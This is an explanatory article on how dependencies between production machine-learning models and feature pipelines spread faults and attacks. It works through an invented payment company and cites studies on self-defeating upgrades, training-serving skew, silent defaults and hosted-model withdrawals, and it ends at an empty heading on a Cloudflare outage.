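# Security risks of model-to-model dependencies and feature pipelines in production AI systems

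## How production systems connect models, features and training data

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input into a prediction, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Companies that run models in production, meaning in live products, seldom use only one. One model's output may become another model's input, serve as training data for a later model, or determine where a request is sent. A fault or an attack in one component can therefore cause damage in another, even if nobody has changed the second component's code.

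These systems can be very large. When someone books a ride through Uber, models check the login for signs of account takeover, complete the destination, estimate the arrival time, set the price and match the rider with a driver. After the trip, other models look for payment fraud and try to prevent chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reverses after a cardholder disputes them. Uber's *From Predictive to Generative*, published in May 2024, reports that the company had more than 5,000 models in production. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that by October 2025 the company's models made over 15 million predictions a second at peak, and that many severe incidents begin with a change in upstream data.

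### Features and feature stores

Models usually take features as input rather than raw records. A feature is a single value, such as the age of an account, the number of payments a card has made in the last ten minutes, or another model's score. The feature pipeline consists of the code and data flows that compute features and deliver them to models. It has to supply features for both training and live use, and the two versions can differ. If the training code counts "payments in the last ten minutes" differently from the live code, the numbers the model receives in production no longer mean what they meant in training. Engineers call this training–serving skew.

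Even collecting the raw data is hard. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) describes how many separate services at Twitter handled the same user and kept their own records, some only as logs. When data is scattered like this, each team writes its own pipeline, repeats other teams' work and ends up defining the same quantity slightly differently.

A feature store is a shared database from which many models read their features, both in training and in live use. *Managing ML Pipelines* (Orr, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) credits several of its own authors with building the first industrial feature store in 2017. An engineer publishes a feature by registering its definition (such as a database query) and how often it needs a refresh, and the store then runs the updates. Other teams can use the feature without writing any code of their own. Uber's store,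 Palette, held more than 20,000 features in 2024. Reuse saves a great deal of work, but an error in one feature can affect dozens of models at once.

Most feature stores consist of two databases. The offline store keeps historical values for training, while the online store keeps current values, often in memory, so that a live model can fetch them quickly. For a feature that changes with every event, such as a running count, Orr and colleagues describe a pipeline that writes each new value to the online store and logs it to the offline one.

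Each training example must contain feature values as they stood at the time of the event it describes. If a payment went through on 3 March and the bank reported it as fraud on 20 March, the example for that payment needs the values as of 3 March. With later values, the model would learn from information that it will never have when it makes a decision. *Introduction*, a page in the documentation of the open-source feature store Feast, calls correctly dated training sets "point-in-time correct" and lists online fraud detection and credit scoring among the product's uses. The same page says that Feast is not a complete solution for lineage, the record of which data, code and models an artifact was made from.

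A live model always fetches a copy of a feature's value, and that copy can become out of date. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (Rajula, 2026) calculates the copy's maximum age by adding the delay before events reach the pipeline, the interval between recalculations, and the delay in reading the value. One feature in the paper's simulation tracks how fast an account's location changes. Its events arrive 15 seconds late and the pipeline recalculates it every 10 seconds, so even when nothing has broken, a model may be working with a value about 25 seconds old, which is long enough for a thief to use a stolen card.

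### One payment, from request to retraining

An invented company, which processes card payments for online shops, serves as the worked example from here on. It runs three models that matter.

- The device-reputation model gives every phone or computer a score between 0 (no sign of abuse) and 1. The device team retrains it every hour.
- The text encoder comes from an outside vendor. An encoder is a model that turns an input such as text or an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other models use as features. This one encodes the text of an order. The company runs its own copy and installs the vendor's updates; so do the vendor's many other customers.
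- The payment-risk model takes the device score, the embedding and some ordinary features, and produces a risk score between 0 and 1. The payments team retrains it every day.

A customer tries to buy a camera for €400 from a phone she has never used before. The shop sends the company the payment details, the device identifier and the text of the order. The live service looks up the stored features: her account is three years old, her card has made one payment in the last ten minutes, and the phone has a reputation score of 0.35. The encoder turns the order text into an embedding. The payment-risk model uses all of this to compute a score of 0.62. The company approves payments below 0.5, blocks those above 0.9 and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer checks the purchase, finds nothing odd and lets the payment through.

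The service writes the features, the score and the decision to a log, which becomes training data once its entries have labels. Paleyes and colleagues define a label as the value that a model is meant to predict from its input, which here is "fraud" or "legitimate". If the bank reverses the payment as fraudulent, the label is "fraud"; if 60 days pass without a reversal, it is "legitimate". A blocked payment never goes through, so the company cannot later find out that it was legitimate, and labels it "fraud" based on its own model's decision. The daily training run joins the labels to the logged features and produces a new version of the model. That version goes into the model registry, a database of trained models and their versions, and the live service loads it from there.

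The team that sets customers' credit limits also reads the log. It found the risk score there and fed it into its own model without telling anyone. That model is an undeclared consumer, meaning a system that uses another model's output without the knowledge of that model's owner. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) describes such consumers mainly as a maintenance problem.

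Real payment systems have the same parts on a much larger scale. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes a fraud model trained on more than 11 billion past transactions, with embeddings that capture what is normal for each business. Nobody can inspect that many transactions by hand. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) contrasts production with research, where a data scientist typically runs each step manually, on one machine, with a fixed dataset. In production, new data flows in, and software retrains, checks and deploys the model. Bad data can therefore affect a deployed model with no person involved, unless an automated check catches it.

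### The system as a graph

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, model a machine-learning system as a directed graph. Each node is a model, and an arrow (an edge) runs from model $v$ to model $w$ when $w$ takes the output of $v$ as an input. Write $x$ for the data that come with a request and $f_v(x)$ for the output of $v$. If $v$ reads no other model, then $f_v(x) = v(x)$, and a model that reads $v$ computes

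$$f_w(x) = w(x, f_v(x)).$$

Here $v$ is the upstream model and $w$ the downstream model, and each uses only the part of $x$ that concerns it. At the payment company, let $d$ be the device-reputation model, $e$ the encoder, $p$ the payment-risk model and $c$ the credit-limit model. Then

$$f_p(x) = p(x, f_d(x), f_e(x)), \qquad f_c(x) = c(x, f_p(x)).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $f_c(x) = c(x, p(x, f_d(x), f_e(x)))$. Credit limits therefore depend on the device-reputation model, although the credit-limit team may not know that model exists and the device team is unaware of the credit-limit team.

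Wu and colleagues give several reasons for not training the whole graph together so that every model adjusts to the others. Different teams own the models, and some belong to cloud providers, whose customers cannot change them. Some models need retraining every few hours, which is impractical for a large language model. Some types of model cannot pass a training signal back to the models before them. One upstream model may also have hundreds or thousands of downstream dependencies, with no obvious way to weigh their competing needs. Each team therefore trains its own model against its own measure of success, and the effects on downstream models go unmeasured unless someone deliberately checks them.

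Every edge in Wu and colleagues' graph represents an output used as an input. Security analysis requires a broader definition, so from here on, "dependency" means any connection through which one model uses another model's output, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or data. There are four kinds of dependency.

In the simplest connection, one model uses another's output as a live feature, as the payment-risk model does with the device score. These connections can also cross company boundaries. Stripe shares its risk signals with card issuers, including Capital One and American Express, which use them when deciding whether to approve a payment.

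With a shared encoder, many models build on the same weights. Orr and colleagues point out that any flaw in an embedding's quality reaches all the models that use it. These flaws are also harder to spot than a bad score. A device score of 7 on a scale from 0 to 1 is clearly wrong, but a single number in an embedding has no meaning by itself, and the usual checks, such as counting missing values, do not detect a shift in how embeddings relate to one another. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) lists the reuse of a trained base model among its top ten risks because the new model may inherit the base model's flaws.

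Model outputs can also serve as training data or labels. Sculley and colleagues observed that a model may influence the selection of its own future training data. At the payment company, for example, an honest customer whom the model blocks by mistake is labelled a fraudster in the next training set. McGraw and colleagues repeat a rumour that early versions of Google Translate learned from web pages that Google Translate had produced.

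Finally, a model's output may determine where a case goes next. Stripe calls its fraud score "the branching variable at every node" of its authentication system. Low-risk payments can skip authentication, while the bank may ask the cardholder to confirm riskier ones. A model cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and passes hard cases to a stronger one, works the same way. An error in the output can keep a case from reaching the component that would have handled it correctly.

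| Kind of dependency | At the payment company | When an upstream change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output read as a live feature | Device score into the payment-risk model; risk score into the credit-limit model | At the next reading |
| Shared encoder | Text encoder into the payment-risk model | When the company installs the vendor's update |
| Output used as training data or a label | Today's blocks into later versions of the payment-risk model | At the next retraining |
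| Output that decides where work goes next | Risk score to approval, human review or block | At the next request |

Wu and colleagues require the graph to be acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start, but the payment-risk model's decisions feed back into its own training data. Treating each trained version as a separate node removes this cycle. Let $p_t$ be the version in use on day $t$, $D_t$ the labelled records at the end of that day and $A$ the training procedure. Then $p_{t+1} = A(D_t)$, and $D_t$ contains labels that came from the decisions of $p_t$ and earlier versions. Arrows now run only forward in time. Labels from one bad day can affect many later versions, because they stay in the training set until someone removes them or they age out.

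### What an attacker may want and what they can reach

Bitton and colleagues sort attackers' goals into tampering, denial of service and information disclosure. In slides on the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, Apostol Vassilev calls much the same goals integrity violations, availability breakdown and privacy compromise. Tampering includes a thief's attempt to get a stolen card accepted. An attacker can deny service by sending inputs that take very long to process, or by causing so many wrong predictions that the company has to switch the model off. Disclosure covers attempts to find out whose payments were in the training data or to copy the model.

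Bitton and colleagues list fifteen assets of a production system that such attacks can target. Seven concern data: the data lake (the central store of raw records), data extraction, validation and preparation, the feature store, labelling, and feature selection. Six concern the model: the training process, the trained model file, the model registry, two rounds of checks on stored data, and a trial on a small share of live traffic. The last two are the service that delivers predictions and the monitoring of its performance. The list describes a pipeline for one model. At the payment company, the device-reputation and payment-risk models each have such a pipeline. The encoder has one too, but it is held by the vendor and the company cannot see it.

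Access matters as much as motive, and at the payment company four positions differ most.

Anyone with a card can send live inputs to the payment company's system. Bitton and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the model's score from those who see only its decision, and the company's customers see only the decision. An attacker may still know more about the system, because anyone can license the vendor's encoder and study an exact copy of that component.

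Customers and intruders are harder to tell apart at the raw data stage, because ordinary customers also supply a small part of the training set. Every payment attempt leaves a record, and many records become training examples. Customers do not choose the labels directly, but their behaviour influences them.

An attacker with write access to the feature store can change live decisions by altering values in the online store, or change the next model by altering the offline store. If one pipeline fills both stores, tampering with it does both. Bitton and colleagues count the feature store as an asset but do not list access to it as a separate access level, which may understate the importance of write access. Their demonstration network includes a path of this kind, from a vulnerable website through the feature store into the training data.

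An attacker with write access to the model registry can replace the model outright.

Bitton and colleagues asked eight specialists in security and adversarial machine learning to compare, in pairs, how hard each position is for an attacker to reach. The specialists rated access to the deployed model file hardest to obtain, with training data and labels also difficult. They rated it easy to manipulate what a sensor measures or to collect a substitute dataset that resembles the real one. Their agreement was strong, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, but these are eight opinions from 2021, not a count of actual break-ins. The resulting scores also rank poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data, as relatively mild because an attacker must first be able to write to the training set. This is easier than the ranking suggests when a company trains its models on its own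 customers' behaviour.

NIST (2025) likewise classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. For a system of connected models, a classification also needs separate entries for where the attacker gets in and where the harm appears. The credit-limit model has no public interface, but a customer can still affect it by changing how a phone behaves. This changes the device score, which changes the risk score that the credit-limit team reads. Each step may pass on only a little of the change, and a path in the graph does not prove that an attack along it would work. But nobody at the company could test this path, because nobody's diagram shows that the credit-limit team reads the risk score.

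## How changing one model can damage the models that use its output

A change to one model can harm another without any attacker, even when the change is an improvement. Sculley and colleagues sum up the reason as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each feature based on all the others, so a change to one feature can affect the weight of the rest. If the device score becomes more informative, the next version of the payment-risk model will give it more weight and may give the account's age less. Changes to training settings or to the way a team selects its data can have similar effects.

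When teams stack corrections on a model's output, later repairs to that model can cause new errors. Suppose the payment-risk model scores payments to travel agencies 0.2 too high. Repairing it would take weeks, so an engineer trains a small second model that reads the risk score and lowers it for travel agencies. Another team later builds a third model on the corrected score. Then the payments team repairs the first model. Its scores for travel agencies fall by 0.2 to the correct level, but the second model still subtracts another 0.2, so fraudulent bookings get through. Sculley and colleagues call such a stack a correction cascade. It can lead to an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. They suggest giving the original model features that distinguish the special cases, so that it learns the correction itself, or accepting the extra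 work of a separate model.

Undeclared consumers such as the credit-limit model arise when an engineer with a deadline uses the most convenient signal. The owners of the model that produces the signal then cannot tell what a change will break, which makes even improvements difficult. The connection can also create a feedback loop that nobody knows about. At the payment company, a higher credit limit changes what a customer buys, and those purchases become training data for the payment-risk model, whose score helped to set the limit. Access restrictions can prevent undeclared use, and a register of consumers can reveal it.

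### When an upgrade defeats itself

The obvious response to an upstream change is to retrain the downstream models. Wu and colleagues showed that this may not be enough. Let $v'$ be the replacement for an upstream model $v$, and $w'$ the version of the downstream model $w$ that its team retrains on the output of $v'$. Each model has a loss $\ell$, a measure of error on a fixed test set, where lower is better. The upgrade is a self-defeating improvement if

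$$\ell_v(v') < \ell_v(v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell_w(w') > \ell_w(w).$$

The upstream model gets better by its own measure, and the downstream model gets worse by its own measure despite the retraining.

To find out how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream error into parts. Write $L$ for expected downstream loss and $w \circ v$ for $w$ working on the output of $v$. Four predictors matter: $w^*$, the best possible one with no restriction on what it reads; $w^\dagger$, the best possible one that reads the output of $v$; $w^\dagger_H$, the best one of the type the downstream team uses, such as a linear model; and $w$, the one that training actually produced. Then

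$$L(w \circ v) - L(w^*) = \underbrace{L(w^\dagger \circ v) - L(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{L(w^\dagger_H \circ v) - L(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{downstream approximation error}} + \underbrace{L(w \circ v) - L(w^\dagger_H \circ v)}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}.$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the three parts add up exactly. For a self-defeating improvement to occur, at least one of them must grow.

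Upstream error grows when the new output contains less of the information the downstream task needs. This may happen because the two teams measure different things, or because the upstream test concentrates on cases that hardly matter downstream. Wu and colleagues give the example of an encoder that learns to separate cats from dogs. A new version might do this better by giving all dogs nearly the same embedding, which would ruin a downstream model that distinguishes breeds. They also cite earlier experiments in which some training techniques made image classifiers more accurate on the ImageNet test but less useful as a basis for other recognition tasks.

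Downstream approximation error grows when the upstream model's output contains the needed information but the downstream team's type of model cannot use it. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the upstream model predicts the positions of points on a plane, and a downstream linear model has to separate two classes of points with a straight line. After the upstream model is upgraded, its predicted positions are closer to the true ones, but no straight line separates the classes well when the points are in their true positions.

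Downstream estimation error grows when a good model of the right type exists but training fails to find it, usually because there is too little data. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a downstream model that has only six training examples. After the upstream model is upgraded, the best boundary between the classes is more complicated, and six examples are no longer enough to find it.

An upgrade can reduce one part of the error while increasing another by more. Suppose, hypothetically, that the four predictors $w^*$, $w^\dagger$, $w^\dagger_H$ and $w$ have error rates of 2%, 5%, 6% and 8% before the upgrade, and 2%, 4%, 8% and 10% after it. Upstream error has fallen from three points to two, so the upgrade delivered better information. But approximation error has risen from one point to four, and the system's total error is two points higher. The split also suggests where to look for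 a repair. More training data can reduce estimation error and a more flexible downstream model can reduce approximation error, but neither can recover information that the upstream model has discarded.

A downstream model with two upstream models can suffer in another way. Let $R(u,v)$ be the lowest downstream loss that anyone could reach from the outputs of $u$ and $v$ together, and let $v_u$ be the best possible partner for $u$. In this simplified notation, the upstream error splits again:

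$$R(u,v) - L(w^*) = \underbrace{R(u,v) - R(u,v_u)}_{\text{compatibility error}} + \underbrace{R(u,v_u) - L(w^*)}_{\text{excess upstream error}}.$$

The best partner for $u$ may not be the best partner for its replacement $u'$. Suppose that, of 100 fraudulent payments, the device score reveals 40 and the order text reveals the other 60. With both features, the payment-risk model can catch all 100. The device team then adds order text to its own model's inputs, and the new device score reveals 60 frauds instead of 40, but they are the same 60 that the text encoder already covered. The device-reputation model has improved by half, yet the payment-risk model, even after perfect retraining, catches 60 frauds instead of 100. Real overlaps are rarely this complete, but Wu and colleagues think related prediction tasks can produce overlap. Their example is a pair of models that predict whether someone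 will click on an advertisement and whether they will buy the product, since a purchase requires a click.

### The driving experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model compares images from two cameras and estimates each point's disparity, the distance the point shifts between the images. The system then calculates depth as $C/\text{disparity}$, where $C$ is a constant of the cameras. Other models use the resulting three-dimensional picture to detect cars and pedestrians.

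The researchers trained the old version of the first model to minimise errors in depth, and the new version to minimise errors in disparity. They evaluated both versions on disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each version's output. The scores below are the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better. The last column shows their scores with the true disparities.

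| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only on nearby ones | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only on nearby ones | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

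For cars, Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to upstream error. The depth error caused by a small disparity error grows with the square of the distance, so it is sixteen times as large at 40 metres as at 10. Training on depth therefore puts more weight on distant points than training on disparity does. The new version was better within 20 metres and worse beyond, and most cars in the test were fairly far away.

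The explanation for pedestrians is different. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new version was more accurate, but the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When the researchers removed the distant pedestrians from the training set, the upgrade helped both detectors, which points to a downstream error. Even with this fix, Point-RCNN scored 34.20, no better than the 34.42 it had scored before either change.

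These results cover one upgrade on one dataset, and a drop of about a point for cars would be thin evidence by itself. The drop of nearly seven points for one pedestrian detector is harder to attribute to chance, although the other design's 3D score barely changed and its score on the view from above fell by only about two points. The results also don't show that upstream improvements are usually harmful. Wu and colleagues say that such improvements often help downstream models too, and the last column of the table shows how much better disparities could have improved the detectors.

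### A recalibrated score and a fixed threshold

In the cases so far, every downstream model has been retrained after the upgrade. At the payment company, the team that runs the credit-limit model does not know that it depends on the device score, so nobody will retrain it in response to a change in that score.

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of abuse, so that 80% of the devices with a score of 0.8 turn out to be abusive. Suppose that only 60% of them do. The device team corrects this with a formula that turns 0.80 into 0.60 and adjusts the other scores without changing the order of the devices. The new score is better calibrated and ranks devices just as well, so it passes all the device team's tests.

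The payment-risk model in use that day was trained on the old device scores. Suppose it adds four times the device score to the log-odds of fraud, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the risk score. Before the recalibration, a payment from one of these devices had a risk score of 0.92, or 2.44 in log-odds. The recalibration lowers the device score by 0.20, which lowers the log-odds by $4 \times 0.20 = 0.80$ to 1.64 and the risk score to 0.84. The company now sends the payment to a reviewer instead of blocking it.

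The credit-limit system also has a rule that blocks an increase for any account that had a payment with a risk score above 0.9 in the past month. Its team chose 0.9 because this blocked about 20,000 of the company's million accounts. As scores on the new scale replace the old ones, the number falls to 12,000. Eight thousand customers become eligible for more credit although nothing about them has changed, and no alarm goes off because every score is still a valid number between 0 and 1. Sculley and colleagues warn against both practices that caused this failure: silently correcting a signal after its consumers have learned to allow for its errors, and keeping a hand-set threshold after the model behind it has changed.

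Retraining the payment-risk model daily does not fix this immediately. Examples are labeled "legitimate" only after 60 days, so for two months after the change, all the legitimate examples have device scores on the old scale. The payments team has to convert those scores with the device team's formula, or the training set will mix two scales.

### Hosted models that change or disappear

A very similar failure occurred publicly with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a text's toxicity between 0 and 1. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted a well-known collection of about 100,000 prompts whose published scores dated from before September 2020. The texts and the toxicity threshold of 0.5 were unchanged, but the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676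 because Jigsaw had retrained the model.

The change also affected conclusions that other people had drawn from the scores. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had been running for only about six months but had scored its models' outputs at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored those outputs, 24 of the 37 models changed position in the main toxicity ranking, and one moved from 35th to 23rd. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned users that scores might change without notice.

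*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found no way for users to stay on a fixed version. In 29 of the papers, researchers used Perspective to filter training data for language models, and in 61 they used it to evaluate language models or their inputs. When the same service is used for both filtering and evaluation, its errors become hard to see. For example, Perspective flags African-American English as toxic too often, so filtering with it removes such text from the training data. Evaluating the model with Perspective then doesn't reveal the loss, because models score better when they avoid the same text.

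Jigsaw will shut down the service after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released the service's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, which can be used for comparison but not to score new text.

Such withdrawals are routine. Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* announced that two older encoders would be withdrawn, embedding-001 in August 2025 and text-embedding-004 in January 2026. Amazon closed its hosted Fraud Detector to new customers on 7 November 2025, though AWS's *Document history* says that existing customers can keep using it as normal. An outright withdrawal is at least easy to notice. In the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*, developers who still called Google's two encoders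 reported getting an error message.

Silently switching encoders does more harm, because embeddings from different encoders are not comparable. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 incidents from open-source projects and companies. In one, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a new encoder, while the search component kept encoding users' questions with the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of documents, and a language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days, until a user complained. Across the collection, failures that raised no error took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

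### Remedies and what they cost

**Version pinning** lets a team keep using a frozen version of an upstream model until it has tested the next one. This would have prevented the damage to the credit-limit system, at least for a while. Sculley and colleagues warn that the frozen version goes stale and that somebody has to maintain several versions at once. Staleness is a serious problem in fraud detection because thieves change their methods. The device team retrains every hour for this reason, and a pinned device score would not reflect the latest methods. With a hosted model, a pin lasts only as long as the provider allows. Google Cloud's *model versions* lists a retirement date of 1 April 2027 for text-embedding-005. The payment company's own copy of the text encoder has no expiry date.

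Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating the outputs of upstream models, so that a score keeps its meaning from one version to the next. The share of cases above a threshold can still change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent. One version gives 200 payments a score of 0.5 and the rest a score of 0. A sharper version gives 100 payments a score of 0.95 and the rest about 0.006. Both are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.9 selects no payments with the first version and 100 with the second. The downstream team can instead relearn its threshold on fresh data after each update, as Sculley and colleagues recommend, or hold back a fixed share of accounts, such as the riskiest 2%, though a fixed share would hide a real rise in fraud. Calibrating an existing score for the first time is also the kind of change that caused the trouble above, so the company has to warn the score's users.

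A team that changes an embedding can translate the new version into the old format, although it can't calibrate the embedding number by number. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that moving to a new embedding at LinkedIn takes months or even quarters because all the downstream models have to be retrained. LinkedIn's engineers learn a matrix $W$ that makes the translated new embedding, $W E_k$, as close as possible to the old embedding, $E_{k-1}$. Downstream models use the translated embedding until their teams retrain them, and LinkedIn found no loss in its metrics when it tested this on live traffic.

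For search, the evidence is much less favourable. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposed a similar translation so that a company could use a new encoder without first re-encoding all its documents. It reported reaching 95 to 99% of what the new encoder finds after full re-encoding. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right comparison is with keeping the old encoder. In one typical upgrade they tested, the new encoder raised the share of relevant documents among the top ten results from 0.8335 to 0.8805, so a translation had to preserve 94.7% of the new encoder's performance just to match the old one. The best of five methods preserved 64%. A method beat the old encoder only in an upgrade between two closely related encoders, and the margin was negligible. These results are compatible with LinkedIn's, because LinkedIn wanted its old models to go on working as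 before and did not expect the translation to improve them. A translation gives a company more time to migrate, but the company still has to re-encode every document before it can retire the old index.

**Training against new errors.** Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{old model right}).$$

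Replacing a model can raise average accuracy and still break cases that used to work. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced a keyword search with newer search models, and each one found relevant passages for more questions overall. On one set of 3,452 questions, the best replacement raised the number from 1,600 to 2,959 but failed on 63 questions that the old search had handled. In a test on another set of questions, an unchanged language model answered using the passages from each search. Only 15 to 21% of the questions that the new search lost went from a right answer to a wrong one, mostly because the language model had already been answering the others wrongly. These new errors affected less than 1% of the questions that the old search had handled. The test covered only one language model, but it suggests that much of the damage from an upstream change does not reach the final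 answer.

A developer can put a limit on negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises the standard method, which comes from Xie and colleagues: minimise the new model's error on condition that the NFR stays below a chosen value. Since training cannot easily enforce such a condition directly, they replace it with a penalty,

$$\text{total loss} = \text{error on the task} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the old model's outputs},$$

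where a larger $\lambda$ holds the new model closer to the old one. Closeness costs some of the improvement. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with classifiers that have to learn new categories, and warns that protecting the old categories can leave the model undertrained on the new ones. The method also guards only against wrong answers. A recalibrated score can leave every right answer right and still move thousands of accounts across somebody else's threshold.

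A team that cannot retrain the upstream model can run the old and new versions side by side. Irankhah and Arif merged the rankings from the old and new searches while keeping the number of passages the same. This cut the number of lost questions from 63 to 12, but it also reduced the net gain over the old search from 1,359 questions to 997. Passing on every passage that either search found avoided all losses of this kind, but the language model had to read up to twice as much text.

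Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried sending only the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Risky requests are hard to identify because no single warning sign worked across tasks and updates, and each request wrongly sent back loses an answer that the new model would have got right. Only one of three cases they discuss brought a clear net gain, which was 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems, on a 164-problem programming test.

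All these safeguards limit the damage when an upstream team optimizes for its own metric. *Optimas* (2025) changes the metric instead. It learns a separate reward for each component, designed so that raising that reward also tends to improve the whole system's result. The payment company could try this with the device-reputation and payment-risk models, but not with the vendor's encoder or with a consumer it does not know about.

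## How faulty feature data spreads through a live service

A faulty feature can also make a downstream model fail, even when nobody has changed any model. The table shows how six such faults might occur at the payment company.

| Fault | What happens | Correct value | Value the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The device-reputation service does not answer | 0.35 | None, or a default |
| Late | Three of a card's payments have not yet reached the pipeline | 4 payments in ten minutes | 1 |
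| Stale | The job that updates device scores stopped yesterday | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Duplicated | The network resends an event and the pipeline counts it twice | 1 payment in ten minutes | 2 |
| Changed units | Account age switches from days to months | 1,095 | 36 |
| Computed differently | Code for past data counts declined payments; the live code does not | 5 payments in ten minutes | 2 |

Apart from the missing score, every wrong value here could also come from a pipeline that is working correctly. After the change of units, for example, a three-year-old account looks 36 days old, so the payment-risk model treats a long-standing customer as a new one.

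Some faults appear only when events stop arriving. Rajula built a test pipeline whose first version recalculated a feature only when a new event arrived, so without new events the old value stayed in place indefinitely. With that bug, a card used for three payments and then left unused would still show three payments "in the last ten minutes" days later.

### Training–serving skew

The last fault in the table is a case of training–serving skew. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* lists three causes: the training and serving pipelines handle data differently, the data changes between training and use, or the model's decisions feed back into its data. Skew can arise even when both pipelines run the same code. For example, a training run that looks up how many complaints a shop has today may find a different number from the one the live model read last month.

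Google's preferred remedy is to log the features that the live model used and train on that log. The team behind YouTube's home page did so and got significantly better results with simpler code. A team that cannot log everything can log a small fraction and compare it with the training data. The same example should get exactly the same score in training and in live use, so a difference probably means an engineering error.

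The payment company already trains on logged features, but a new feature has no log. To use it immediately, the payments team has to calculate its past values from stored records, often with different code, which is how the last fault in the table arises.

Logging also becomes expensive when the inputs are long. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, feeds its recommendation models each user's past actions, and these histories grew from 50 actions in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *USDB* that ByteDance's models often improve in offline tests and then do worse in live trials. They say a primary cause is that the histories used in training differ from those the live model saw.

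Late-arriving records explain much of the difference. Suppose someone finishes a video at 12:00, the model makes a recommendation at 12:10, and the record of the video arrives at 12:40. A training pipeline that selects records by event time will include the video, although the live model had no record of it. The pipeline therefore also has to track when each record arrived. ByteDance's system gives records version numbers that reflect their arrival. For each request, it logs only the most recent actions and the latest version available to the model. It then rebuilds the rest of the history from storage, leaving out anything that arrived later.

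Training on the feature values the live model received removes the mismatch, but it also carries any faults in those values into the next model. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, using the example of an app release in which the sound does not work. Models retrained on the corrupted audio features adapt to them, so performance drops again when engineers repair the sound. Testing each new model before release may not help, because the test examples come from the same days and are corrupted too. Engineers also often need longer to fix such a bug than the few hours between retrainings.

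### Why a silent default can be worse than a crash

When a feature is missing, code often substitutes a default value. Suppose, as before, that the payment-risk model adds four times the device score to the log-odds of fraud. A thief pays from a phone with a device score of 0.80, and the company blocks the payment because its risk score is 0.92. If the device service fails and the code substitutes 0 for the device score, the log-odds fall by $4 \times 0.80 = 3.2$, from 2.44 to −0.76. The risk score falls to 0.32, and the company approves the payment without a review.

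A crash would have stopped payments, and an engineer would have been investigating within minutes. With the default, every request succeeds, and the first sign of trouble may be chargebacks weeks later. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in services that run language models, explains that such failures last because the service still returns a normal response and so passes its health checks.

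*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents and found that 19 had triggered no alert. People discovered them through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. None of the infrastructure failures was silent. The sample is small and cannot include failures that nobody noticed, so the real share of silent failures may be higher.

*Zero-Scan Data Quality* (Verma, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) reports two cases from LinkedIn. In the first, the share of missing values in a feature store of job embeddings rose sharply and made downstream models worse for three days before somebody found the problem by hand. In the second, an old data job began marking every record in an important table as inactive and dropped about 3% of the rows. The bad data reached 17 downstream applications and reports for customers.

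Crashes still do harm. For a payment company, an hour without payments may cost more than an hour of extra fraud. The problem with a silent default is that the service keeps running without anyone having weighed these losses. At Cloudflare, the same file caused both a crash and a silent default on the same day.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

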